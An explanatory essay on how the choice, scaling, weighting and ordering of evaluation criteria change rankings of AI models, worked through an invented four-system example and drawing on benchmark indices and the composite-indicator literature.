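# How the ordering and weighting of evaluation criteria change rankings of AI systems and developers

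## From a table of scores to a ranking

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra stood five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a widely cited index of model capability (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Six days later the two models were level, after Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes the index, changed its tests, grading and weights.

Rankings like this one are common in AI. Companies and research groups test AI systems on coding, scientific questions, refusal of harmful requests, price and much else, and a few projects, such as the AI Safety Index, grade the developers instead. Each thing an evaluator scores is a criterion. The results form a score table, with one row per system and one column per criterion. To turn this table into a ranking, someone has to decide how much each criterion counts, or which criterion comes first. Two people who agree on every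 score can therefore still produce different rankings.

Sorting a single column of scores from high to low ranks the systems, but a table with two or more columns has no natural order. *COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025), a paper on choosing among machine-learning models, describes two ways to create one: compare systems on the criteria in a fixed sequence, or use a function to combine all the scores into one number per system. It describes this choice as unavoidable, whether or not people make it explicitly.

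### A worked example

The four systems below are invented. Their scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better in every column.

| System | Capability | Safety | Cost-efficiency | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 60 | 71.7 |
| C | 60 | 85 | 65 | 70.0 |
| D | 70 | 55 | 50 | 58.3 |

Equal weights give the order B, C, A, D. B has the highest average score, though it isn't the best on any single criterion. With the same scores, a reader who puts capability first gets A, B, D, C, and one who puts safety first gets C, B, A, D.

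### The steps, and where judgement enters

The first step is choosing the criteria, which is already a value judgement because leaving a criterion out has the same effect on the ranking as giving it a weight of zero. If we leave cost-efficiency out of the example and average the other two columns, A (75.0) overtakes C (72.5). Artificial Analysis publishes an index that combines nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company also measures multilingual performance and speech but reports them separately, so they do not affect a model's place in the index.

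The next step, scoring, also involves judgement, although it looks the most like plain measurement. One of the nine tests, AutomationBench-AA, gives models tasks in simulated business software. A model that breaks a single guardrail (a condition it must leave intact) gets zero for the task, no matter how many objectives it completed. Another evaluator might have deducted half the marks for the same violation.

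The evaluator then has to put the columns on a common scale, a step known as normalisation. Dollars per task cannot be added to percentages of correct answers, and for cost, lower is better. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises builders of indices to orient every indicator so that higher means better, and then to rescale. A common method, min-max, subtracts the column's lowest value from each score, divides the result by the column's range and multiplies by 100.

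Rescaling the scores can change the ranking. In the example, min-max rescaling erases B's lead under equal weights, leaving B and C tied at 66.7. Cost-efficiency scores run only from 50 to 65, while the other two columns each span 30 points. Giving all three columns the same range therefore doubles the value of a point of cost-efficiency relative to a point of capability or safety, which helps C, the most cost-efficient system. Min-max also makes each system's score depend on which others are in the table. Removing D, the weakest of the four, raises the safety column's minimum from 55 to 60, which puts C ahead of B, 66.7 to 65.6.

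A fixed range avoids that dependence, but someone has to choose the range. For its knowledge-work test AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis computes an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. It subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The test has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 points on the 100-point index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points, even though the stated weight would still be 15%.

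Javaloy and colleagues show that the choice of method can change which model is selected, even when the criteria are given equal importance. They applied several methods to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of language models, weighting average benchmark score and carbon dioxide emissions equally. A plain weighted sum selected a version of Qwen2.5-32B, which is in the top 1% for performance but only the top 87% for emissions. A second method, which divides each criterion by its maximum before adding, selected a version of GPT-2, which is among the very lowest emitters but near the bottom for performance, in the top 91%. Their own method, which replaces each score with the model's relative position among all the models, selected a version of Qwen2.5-7B that is in the top 18% on both criteria. This seems the most sensible interpretation of "equal importance", but it is still an interpretation,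 because it assumes that overtaking a given share of the other models is equally valuable on either criterion, regardless of the size of the underlying gaps in performance or emissions.

The value judgement is most visible in the choice of weights or the order of the criteria. Weights are the numbers by which the evaluator multiplies the scores before adding them, and they sum to 1. The European Commission guide recommends a weighting method that "aligns with the goals of the index", which leaves the choice of goals to whoever builds it. When Artificial Analysis raised the weight of its agents category from 25% to 34% in June 2026, it said it wanted to put more emphasis on agentic tasks, in which a model acts through software over many steps. No test result could have shown that 34% was the correct figure. Using equal weights is no more neutral, because it means judging that the criteria,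 as the evaluator has divided them up, matter equally.

The last step is to combine the scores and sort the results, and most benchmarks combine them by averaging. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) collect the objections to averaging: a few outlying tasks can dominate the mean, and averaging assumes that the size of the difference between scores is meaningful, which is doubtful for a criterion such as interpretability, where an evaluator may only be able to say which of two models is better. An average also hides how much a model's scores vary between categories. For example, Raschka's (2026) online gallery of model architectures lists Mistral Large 4 with an overall score of 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, and category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

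An average is a compensatory rule, meaning that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. For example, A's 90 for capability partly makes up for its 60 for safety. Under strict priority this cannot happen, because the most important criterion determines the order and later criteria only break ties.

Statisticians who rank countries by industrial competitiveness or innovation have the same problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, contains technical guidelines for such rankings.

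### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some systems can be compared without setting priorities among the criteria. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the example, A dominates D because it scores higher on capability and safety and the same on cost-efficiency. B also dominates D because it scores higher on all three.

To see why dominance settles a pair, take the difference between the two weighted totals. Write w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights on capability, safety and cost-efficiency:

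- A minus D = 20w₁ + 5w₂ + 0w₃
- B minus D = 5w₁ + 25w₂ + 10w₃
- C minus D = −10w₁ + 30w₂ + 15w₃

The first two lines contain no negative term, so D scores below A and B under any positive weights. The weights must all be positive because A and D would tie at 50 if cost-efficiency took the whole weight. In the third line the capability term is negative because D is more capable than C, so a heavy enough weight on capability puts D above C. Whenever each system in a pair leads on at least one criterion, either can come out ahead if nearly all the weight goes to a criterion where it leads. Dominance fixes the order of two of the example's six pairs, A–D and B–D, so only the other four can be sensitive to the weights.

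The systems that no other system dominates make up the Pareto front, here A, B and C. D is not on the front, so it can never come first under positive weights. It need not come last, and the capability-first ranking puts it third, above C, even though C is on the front. Normalisation does not change which systems dominate which as long as it keeps each column in its original order, so the problem with min-max described above does not affect dominance.

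How many systems dominance rules out depends on the table. The Open LLM Leaderboard, as Javaloy and colleagues used it, scored 2,148 models on six benchmarks and the cost of running the model. Only 487 were on the Pareto front. A buyer can therefore discard more than three quarters of the list without stating any preferences, but choosing between any two of the remaining models involves a trade-off. Adding criteria generally makes dominance rule out fewer systems. A dominated system may lead on the new criterion, and the new criterion cannot create dominance between two systems that each already beat the other on something.

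Very small differences can decide which models are on the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that both models score 53 on the index at their highest settings, and that Astra costs $3.26 per task while Fable 5.1 costs $7.63. Astra dominates on those figures, yet Artificial Analysis listed both models on its frontier of index score against cost, presumably because Fable 5.1 was ahead by a fraction of a point before rounding.

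### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Once a change of priorities has produced a second ranking, it is useful to have a number for how much moved. Rank correlation supplies one: it equals 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's rho, the most familiar version, starts from the difference d between each system's positions in the two rankings. For n systems without ties,

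rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The equal-weights order is B, C, A, D, and the safety-first order is C, B, A, D. B and C each move by one place and the others stay where they are, so the squared differences in rank sum to 2, and Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's tau, the other common measure, is based on how many pairs keep their order. Five of the six pairs do and one changes, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Both measures are 0 between the equal-weights order and the capability-first order A, B, D, C.

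The winner has changed here, even though a rho of 0.8 sounds like good agreement. Rho would also have been 0.8 if A and D had swapped places at the bottom instead, because the formula treats all positions alike. In a longer list, a change of winner lowers rho even less. If the first two of 100 systems trade places and nothing else moves, rho is 0.99999. That figure is close to useless to someone who will buy or deploy only the top system, so a report on the stability of a ranking should state whether the leader changed, alongside any correlation. Artificial Analysis did something like this in August 2026, when it replaced the language models that grade some of its tests. It described the overall rankings as largely consistent and added that Claude Opus 5 was still first.

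### Priorities and sampling error

Rankings also change because the scores are uncertain. A model may answer the same question differently on a second run, and any test includes only a sample of the possible questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and plots each average score with a band of one standard error on either side.

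In rankings built from votes, the uncertainty in the scores can be large compared with the gaps between them. Arena, a website where users vote between answers from anonymous models, publishes an interval with each score. In the week of 12 to 18 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 1525 ± 9 and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507 ± 8, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude Opus 5.5's interval overlaps those of all the models from third to ninth, and IT之家 advises readers to treat gaps within the error as ties.

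More votes or test runs will narrow such intervals, but they can't determine how much capability a given gain in safety is worth. Suppose that every score in the four-system example has an independent standard error of 2 points. A leads C by 30 points on capability, more than ten times the standard error of that difference, and C leads A by 25 points on safety, nearly nine times the standard error. Further testing would hardly change either lead, and which system should rank higher would still depend on the reader's priorities.

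Under equal weights, B's average is only 1.7 points higher than C's, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.6, so a new round of testing could easily reverse their order. A modest shift of weight away from capability could also reverse it, even if the scores were exact.

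## Weighted averages and the weight at which two systems swap places

A weighted average gives each system the total

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the system's scores on the n criteria and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. A ranking depends only on the differences between totals. For two systems A and B, subtracting one sum from the other gives

S(A) − S(B) = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where each g is the score gap on one criterion, A's score minus B's. A ranks above B when this sum is positive. A criterion on which the two systems score the same drops out of the comparison, however heavy its weight.

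The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between the criteria. With 50% on capability and 25% on safety, one extra point of capability offsets a loss of two points of safety. In *Ratings and rankings*, a statistical study of six published indices of countries and universities, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) take this ratio as the relative importance that the builders of an index have revealed, whether or not they state it. Someone who cannot say how important safety is in the abstract may still be able to say whether they would give up two points of safety for one of capability.

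### The switching weight

Suppose that we change the weight on capability, w, and let the other criteria share the remaining 1 − w in fixed proportions. Write g for A's lead over B on capability, and h for the average of the gaps on the other criteria, weighted in those proportions. The difference between the totals is then

S(A) − S(B) = wg + (1 − w)h.

Setting this to zero and solving for w gives the switching weight, at which the two systems change places:

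w* = h / (h − g).

If A leads on capability and trails on the rest, w* is the size of the gap on the rest divided by the sum of the sizes of the two gaps. If the same system leads on both, no weight between 0 and 1 makes the systems swap.

In the four-system example, A leads B by 15 points on capability and trails it by 20 on safety and 10 on cost-efficiency. If safety and cost-efficiency have equal weights, h is −15 and the switching weight is 15/30, or 50%. B leads C by 15 points on capability and trails it by 5 on each of the other two criteria, so they swap places at 5/20, or 25%. The same calculation for the remaining pairs gives the ranking at every capability weight.

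| Weight on capability | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Under 25% | C, B, A, D |
| 25% to 40% | B, C, A, D |
| 40% to 50% | B, A, C, D |
| 50% to 69% | A, B, C, D |
| Over 69% | A, B, D, C |

Equal weights put capability at 33.3%. B stays ahead of C until that weight falls by about 8 percentage points, and ahead of A until it rises by nearly 17. Someone who is unsure whether capability deserves 30% or 45% can therefore pick B without deciding, but someone who is unsure between 20% and 30% can't, because C overtakes B within that range.

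The switching weight also depends on how the other criteria share the remaining weight. If it all goes to safety, capability needs a weight of 57% for A to overtake B; if it all goes to cost-efficiency, 40% is enough. B and C swap places at 25% either way, because C leads B by 5 points on both safety and cost-efficiency. Reports that publish a switching weight should therefore include how the other weights were adjusted.

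### Spread and effective weight

Each weight multiplies the difference between two systems' scores, so a criterion on which all systems score nearly the same has little influence even if its weight is large. Suppose an evaluator gives 60% to a safety test on which every system scores between 98 and 99, and 40% to a capability test on which scores range from 50 to 80. The safety test can separate two systems' totals by at most 0.6 points, while the capability test can separate them by up to 12. The ranking will depend almost entirely on capability, even though the evaluator gave safety more weight.

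Statisticians distinguish the stated weight from the effective weight, the influence a criterion has on the result once the spread of its scores comes into play. One definition, from psychologists who studied test scores in the 1960s, is the covariance of the weighted criterion with the total, divided by the variance of the total:

effective weight of criterion j = cov(wⱼxⱼ, S) / var(S).

Effective weights defined in this way sum to 1, but some can be negative, so Paruolo and colleagues prefer a different measure. It is the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one criterion were held fixed. When the relation between the criterion and the total is linear, this fraction is the squared correlation between them.

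Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so gives each a weight of one third. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, but publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each, so publications largely determine the ranking. (The preprint gives 1/63 for teaching and administration, but its own formula yields 1/9.)

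### Normalisation as hidden weighting

The dean can correct the imbalance by rescaling the columns, but dividing each column by a number amounts to choosing weights. Min-max divides each column by its range, so equal weights on the rescaled scores give the same ranking as weights proportional to 1/range on the original scores. In the example the ranges are 30, 30 and 15, so equal weights after min-max are equivalent to original weights of 25% on capability, 25% on safety and 50% on cost-efficiency. That puts capability exactly at the switching weight for B and C, which is why min-max turned B's lead into a tie.

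Removing D puts C ahead because it narrows the range for safety to 25 and shifts the implied weights to 23.8% for capability, 28.6% for safety and 47.6% for cost-efficiency. B and C change places although neither system's scores have changed, which is called a rank reversal. Adding a system can cause a reversal in the other direction, even if nobody would choose that system. If a system that scores 60 for capability, 55 for safety and 5 for cost-efficiency joins the original four, the range for cost-efficiency grows from 15 to 60, its implied weight falls from 50% to 20%, and B takes the lead again.

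Z-scores are the common alternative. The evaluator subtracts the column's mean from each score and divides the result by the column's standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean. Every column then has the same variance, which would solve the dean's problem. The method uses all the scores in a column rather than only the two extremes. In the example, equal weights on z-scores correspond to 28% on capability, 24% on safety and 47% on cost-efficiency, and B stays slightly ahead of C. But the mean and standard deviation also depend on which systems are in the table, and removing D puts C ahead here too.

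Neither method is always better. Paruolo and colleagues note that z-scores may work poorly when a column is very skewed or has a long tail, and that they make successive editions of an index hard to compare if the mean and variance change. Min-max with fixed endpoints keeps editions comparable but leaves the columns with different variances, so the effective weights still differ from the stated ones.

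Rank-based scaling ignores the size of the gaps between scores. COPA, a rank-based method by Javaloy and colleagues, uses the fact that applying a continuous variable's cumulative distribution function to the variable itself gives values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true distribution is unknown, so COPA estimates it from the models' ranks. After scaling, 0.5 marks the median model on every criterion, whatever the original unit.

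The COPA paper's synthetic test shows how comparing errors without rescaling them can distort model selection. One prediction error ranges from 0 to 0.2 and the other from 0.5 to 3.0. The selection rule weights both errors and picks the model whose larger weighted error is smallest. Because the second error is so much larger, any weight below 75% on the first error leads the rule to pick a model that ignores the first error entirely. Min-max scaling reduces this bias but does not remove it, since the second error has a longer tail. With COPA's scaling, changing the weight gradually moves the choice gradually along the Pareto front.

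On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Javaloy and colleagues found a related difference between COPA and an older technique, the analytic hierarchy process. When performance and emissions were equally important, the older technique also selected a reasonable model, a version of Falcon3-7B in the top 7% for performance and the top 21% for emissions. But as they varied the importance of emissions, it selected only a few of the models on the front. A user of such a method could change their priorities considerably, get the same recommendation, and wrongly conclude that it was robust.

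Ranks have drawbacks too. Two neighbouring models count as one place apart whether their scores are nearly equal or very different. Ranks also depend on which other models are in the table. In the example, B and C tie on average rank, and removing D again puts C ahead. This effect shrinks as the table grows, since dropping one model out of 2,148 can hardly change any other model's relative position.

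The geometric mean takes a different approach, multiplying the scores instead of adding them:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ.

Philip Fleming and John Wallace made the classic case for the geometric mean in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), a paper on computer benchmarks. Engineers at the time often divided each machine's running times by those of a reference machine and averaged the ratios. Suppose machine X takes 10 seconds on one program and 40 on another, and machine Y takes 20 on each. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, so it rates the machines as equal whichever one is the reference. Multiplying all the machines' times on one program by the same constant changes their geometric means by the same factor, so their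 order stays the same.

With equal weights, the geometric mean of the original example scores is 71.1 for B, 69.2 for C, 64.6 for A and 57.7 for D. Removing D does not change the other results, because no system's result depends on another's. The switching-weight formula still works if we replace each score gap with the difference between the logarithms of the scores. B then leads when capability has a weight between 24% and 56%, a wider interval than under the ordinary average. The interval widens because the geometric mean counts proportional changes, so a fall from 20 to 10 on a criterion lowers the mean by the same proportion as a fall from 80 to 40, and a low score is harder to make up for. According to Paruolo and colleagues, the United Nations gave this reason for moving its Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010. They also recalculated the 2010 index with an ordinary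 average and found that the relative importance of health, education and income hardly changed, because the three had similar variances and covariances.

The geometric mean works badly with min-max scaling, which gives the lowest system in every column a zero. A single zero makes the whole product zero. In the example, A, C and D each have at least one zero, so only B would score above zero. The geometric mean also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Adding 500 to every score in a column doesn't change the ranking under an ordinary average, but it can under a geometric mean.

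| Method, equal weights | All four systems | After removing D |
|---|---|---|
| Average of original scores | B, C, A, D | B, C, A |
| Average after min-max | B and C tied, A, D | C, B, A |
| Average of z-scores | B, C, A, D | C, B, A |
| Average of ranks | B and C tied, A, D | C, B, A |
| Geometric mean of original scores | B, C, A, D | B, C, A |

The two methods that keep the remaining systems in the same order after D is removed do so because they take the original scale as given. That is reasonable when a point means something comparable in every column, as it might for several tests marked as percentages, but anyone using these methods still has to justify that comparability. When criteria have different units, a fixed conversion chosen in advance protects against rank reversal in the same way.

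### How one index converts an Elo rating

The formula for AA-Briefcase, (Elo − 500) / 2,000, is an example of a fixed conversion. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company anchors the Elo scale by setting GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, to 1,000. That rating converts to 0.25, which adds 3.75 points to the model's index score at the test's weight of 15%. The company freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so models added later can't change it.

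The divisor of 2,000 determines how much a lead on AA-Briefcase counts relative to a lead on the other tests. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific tasks that models carry out through a command line, also has a weight of 15%. A lead of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds 0.75 points to the index, the same as a lead of 5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, or three to four tasks. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. The index therefore treats being the better of two models in 64% of office tasks as equal to solving three or four more scientific tasks out of 70, a judgment that depends on a divisor few readers of the ranking will look up.

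Suppose one model leads another by 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase and trails it by one index point on everything else combined. It is 0.25 points behind overall with the divisor at 2,000, but would be half a point ahead at 1,000, and the two would tie at 1,500. Halving the divisor has the same effect on the gaps between models as doubling this test's weight and keeping the other weights fixed.

A narrower range would also lower the rating at which the converted score reaches its cap. That rating is now 2,500. With a divisor of 1,000 it would be 1,500, and any two models rated above that would receive the same score. The test would then have more influence on the order of middling models and none on the order of the strongest. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to change the constants as models improve, to keep the test informative.

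Even a purely statistical revision can change the test's influence on the index. Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase changed only how Artificial Analysis fits the ratings, and the company reports that scores shifted while the rank order largely held. But the index uses the ratings, not the ranks, so a new fit that spreads the models further apart on the Elo scale raises the test's effective weight, and one that draws them together lowers it. The stated weight stays at 15% in both cases.

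### Correlated criteria and double counting

Criteria with equal spread can still differ in influence if some of them are correlated. In Paruolo and colleagues' next example, the dean has standardised all three columns. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the total score is 0.66 for teaching and for administration, but only 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications even though the formula weights them equally.

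The four-system example has the same defect. Safety and cost-efficiency have a correlation of 0.98, so they rank the systems almost identically, and both correlate negatively with capability. Under equal weights on the original scores, the effective weights by the covariance formula are 71% for safety, 32% for cost-efficiency and −3% for capability. Capability's weight still matters, because B loses the lead if that weight falls below 25%. A report on a ranking could usefully give both figures, since the effective weight describes how closely the totals follow a criterion and the switching weight describes how the ranking would respond if the evaluator changed the weights.

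In published indices, an indicator's stated weight can differ substantially from its effective share. The 2009 Human Development Index gave 33% to income and 11% to school enrolment. All its indicators correlated strongly with one another, and Paruolo and colleagues found that holding either income or enrolment fixed would remove around 80% of the variance in the index. They describe the weights in such a case as "little more than cosmetic". In a *Times Higher Education* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but an effective share of about 9%.

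Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, tried to close such gaps by searching for weights that would give each component its intended influence. Their first case, the Resource Governance Index, rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and minerals. Its builders gave reporting practices a weight of 40% and three other components 20% each, but the effective shares were 30% for reporting and 21%, 28% and 21% for the others. Reaching the intended shares required a weight of 130% on reporting and −46% on safeguards, so a country would lose points for having good safeguards. When Becker and colleagues required positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting, yet its effective share reached only 37%. South Africa dropped 31 places under those weights.

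The Good Country Index, which rates 125 countries on what they contribute to the rest of the world, gives its seven components equal weights. Their effective shares ranged from 1.7%, for international peace and security, to 23.5%, for culture and for world order. Peace and security correlated negatively with the other six components, so its contribution to the total mostly cancelled out. Reweighting the components to bring their effective shares closer to the stated weights moved Ireland from first place to 21st and Sudan up 86 places. Becker and colleagues rightly do not recommend adopting the new weights blindly. Matching effective to stated weights assumes that the index's builder cared about shares of variance. The builder may instead have cared about the exchange rate between components, in which case the original weights already worked as intended.

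In AI evaluation, the same problem most often appears as double counting, where several tests of one skill give that skill extra weight. Suppose an evaluator replaces the capability column in the example with two capability tests, gives every system its old capability score on both, and averages all four columns equally. Capability now has half the weight, which is the switching weight for A and B, so they tie at 72.5. If the evaluator adds a third such test, A wins 76 to 73. Capability gets this extra weight because the evaluator had more tests of it, not because anyone decided it mattered more. Capability tests are usually easier to find than good safety tests.

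Grouping tests into categories and fixing the weight of each category prevents this drift. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index gives each of its four categories 25%, so adding a third coding test would reduce the weight of the other two but leave coding at 25%. The categories still overlap. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% of the index under coding, and Terminal-Bench-Science for 15% under science. In both, the model works in a terminal, and automated tests mark the result pass or fail. Skill at operating a terminal therefore contributes to a quarter of the index, as much as a whole category. That may suit someone choosing a model for terminal work, but it would partly mislead someone who reads the science score as a measure of scientific knowledge.

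A more technical remedy changes how the scores are combined. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) applied it to the Global AI Index, the news company Tortoise's ranking of 62 countries by AI capacity. They argue that a weighted sum of two highly correlated criteria counts the same information twice, and they replace the sum with a Choquet integral, a form of average that can treat pairs of criteria as overlapping. For an overlapping pair, it gives part of the weight to the higher of the two scores and less to each score separately.

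If two equally important coding tests have an overlap of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined score is 0.6 times the higher result plus 0.2 times each result. A model with 90 and 50 gets 82, compared with 70 under a plain average. Raising the 50 to 90 then adds 8 points instead of 20, because the two tests mostly measure the same thing.

Campello and colleagues set the overlaps automatically from the correlations in the data, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate them. But a high correlation does not prove that two criteria measure the same thing, and whether two tests are redundant depends partly on what they are for. Models that refuse to help with biological weapons may also tend to refuse to help with cyberattacks, yet a regulator could want full credit and full penalties for each. The correlation also comes from the systems in the table, and may disappear when developers train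 the next generation differently.

### When equal weights are good enough

Because stated weights are an unreliable guide to influence, arguing over them may seem pointless. Psychologists reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s for a different reason. When they predicted outcomes such as students' grades from several scores, equal weights often did about as well as weights fitted to the data.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects evidence on how well equal weights predict outcomes compared with fitted ones. At the University of Oregon, Dawes tried to predict how faculty would later rate 111 graduate students, using an admissions test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's earlier college. An equally weighted sum of the three standardised scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Fitted weights, tested on students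 outside the fitting sample, reached 0.38, and the admissions committee's judgement reached 0.19. Equal weights beat fitted ones in three of the four studies for which Dawes reports both figures. In the fourth, on the diagnosis of psychiatric patients, equal weights reached 0.34 and fitted weights 0.46. Even randomly chosen weights predicted fairly well, as long as every criterion counted in the right direction.

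*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose that k uncorrelated, standardised criteria predict an outcome, and that their true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. Replacing every weight with 0.5 loses little accuracy. Wainer puts the expected loss at under k/96 of the outcome's variance, but averaging the squared error over his interval gives k/48. With three criteria, the loss is therefore about 6% rather than 3%, which is still modest. Fitted weights also pick up noise from the sample, which equal weights avoid because they are not estimated from it.

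Both psychologists attach conditions. The evaluator must orient all the criteria in the same direction and standardise them first; Dawes calls equal weighting of unlike scales without that step "nonsensical". The criteria should also correlate positively with one another, or at least not negatively. A small case shows how much depends on this. Let one person rank by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are standardised scores with correlation r. The correlation between their two totals is

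(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

When the correlation between the criteria is r = 0.7, the two people's rankings agree almost completely, with a correlation of 0.96. For unrelated criteria, Dawes gives a correlation of 0.80 between the rankings. This falls to 0.50 at r = −0.5 and to zero at r = −0.8. In the four-system example, capability and safety have a correlation of −0.54.

The argument for equal weights is therefore strong when benchmark scores all rise together as models improve, and it is probably not worth arguing at length over whether coding should count for 20% or 30%. The argument is much weaker for criteria that trade off against each other, as capability and cost often do. Equal weights are also a good substitute for fitted weights because fitted weights are noisy estimates, whereas the weights in most rankings express priorities. If one hospital places more weight on safety than another,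 neither has made an error that averaging would correct. Dawes and Wainer both extend their advice to cases with no measurable outcome, but they still assume that every criterion reflects a single underlying quality, such as professional promise.

A positive correlation between two criteria across a whole table can mislead someone choosing from the top of it, because the two criteria rank the systems on their Pareto front in exactly opposite orders. If one system on the front scores higher than another on the first criterion, it must score lower on the second, or it would dominate the other. With more criteria the opposition is looser, but discarding the dominated systems still removes many of the pairs on which the criteria agree. A buyer who sensibly discards them first is left with the systems for which the choice of weights matters most.

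In Dawes's best-known example, officials in Denver in the 1970s could not agree on new ammunition for the city's police, and two researchers suggested giving equal weight to stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts' ratings for the two risks were almost identical, so harm in effect counted twice. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the standard one, and the city council accepted it. It would have beaten the standard bullet under any positive weights, but choosing it over the seven other bullets on the Pareto front depended on the weights.

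## Strict priority among criteria: lexicographic rankings

A weighted average lets every criterion influence the result. Under strict priority, the evaluator puts the criteria in order of importance, and each one matters only for systems that tie on all the criteria above it. Dictionaries order words in the same way, turning to the second letter only when the first letters match, hence the name lexicographic ranking. The steps are:

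1. Put the criteria in order of importance.
2. Sort the systems by their scores on the first criterion.
3. Sort any systems that tie by their scores on the second criterion, then any that still tie by the third, and so on.
4. Give systems that tie on every criterion the same place.

Three criteria have six possible orders, which give these rankings of the four-system example:

| Order of criteria | Ranking |
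|---|---|
| Capability, safety, cost-efficiency | A, B, D, C |
| Capability, cost-efficiency, safety | A, B, D, C |
| Safety, capability, cost-efficiency | C, B, A, D |
| Safety, cost-efficiency, capability | C, B, A, D |
| Cost-efficiency, capability, safety | C, B, A, D |
| Cost-efficiency, safety, capability | C, B, A, D |

A wins under two orders and C under four. B has the highest average under equal weights but never wins, because it is second in every column. A system can win only if it leads or ties for the lead on the first criterion, so strict priority favours specialists over all-rounders. Strict priority still respects dominance, with A above D in all six rows because any criterion that separates them favours A.

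### When the rest of the order has no effect

The six orders produce only two different rankings. No two systems tie on capability or on safety, so when either comes first, that criterion alone determines the ranking. A and D tie on cost-efficiency, but both other criteria break the tie in A's favour. In general, if no two systems tie on the first criterion, the order of the remaining criteria makes no difference. Ten criteria can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but if no two systems tie on any of them, those orders produce at most ten rankings.

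Whether scores tie depends largely on how precisely the evaluator reports them. Suppose the evaluator in the example reports safety only as a band (40–59, 60–79 or 80–99) and leaves the other columns unchanged. B and C then tie in the top band, so when safety comes first, the second criterion determines the winner. B wins if that criterion is capability, and C wins if it is cost-efficiency.

Olympic medal tables rank countries by gold medals, then silver, then bronze. All three criteria affect the ranking because medal counts are small whole numbers and often tie. Hnatiienko, a researcher at Taras Shevchenko National University of Kyiv, has analysed the table for Paris 2024. The United States and China each won 40 golds, so the United States finished first with 44 silvers to China's 27. Italy and Germany tied on both golds and silvers, and Italy finished higher because it had more bronzes.

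Ni, Ding and Spector (2024) note in *DALex*, a paper on evolving computer programs, that when errors are continuous, two candidates are unlikely to share the lowest error on a test case, so a strict-priority method stops after the first case. Likewise, an evaluator who publishes a strict order of ten criteria, with scores to one decimal place, may in effect be ranking the systems by only the first.

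### Indifference thresholds and cycles

An evaluator can set an indifference threshold and treat any two scores closer than this as tied. This makes sense if gaps below the threshold are within the measurement error or too small to matter to a user.

Suppose capability comes first and safety second, and capability gaps of less than 12 points count as ties. A is clearly ahead of the others. B leads D by 5 points and D leads C by 10, so safety decides both pairs, placing B and C above D. The ranking becomes A, B, C, D, which moves C from last to third.

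With a threshold of 16 points, the rule breaks down:

- A and B are 15 points apart on capability, so safety decides and B ranks above A.
- B and C are also 15 points apart, so safety decides and C ranks above B.
- A and C are 30 points apart, so capability decides and A ranks above C.

No ranking agrees with all three results. Cycles like this can occur when two gaps below the threshold add up to one above it. Someone who compares the systems two at a time and keeps the winner each time will end up with whichever of the three they consider last. Following the advice to treat Arena scores within the margin of error as ties can also produce cycles if a second criterion, such as price, breaks those ties.

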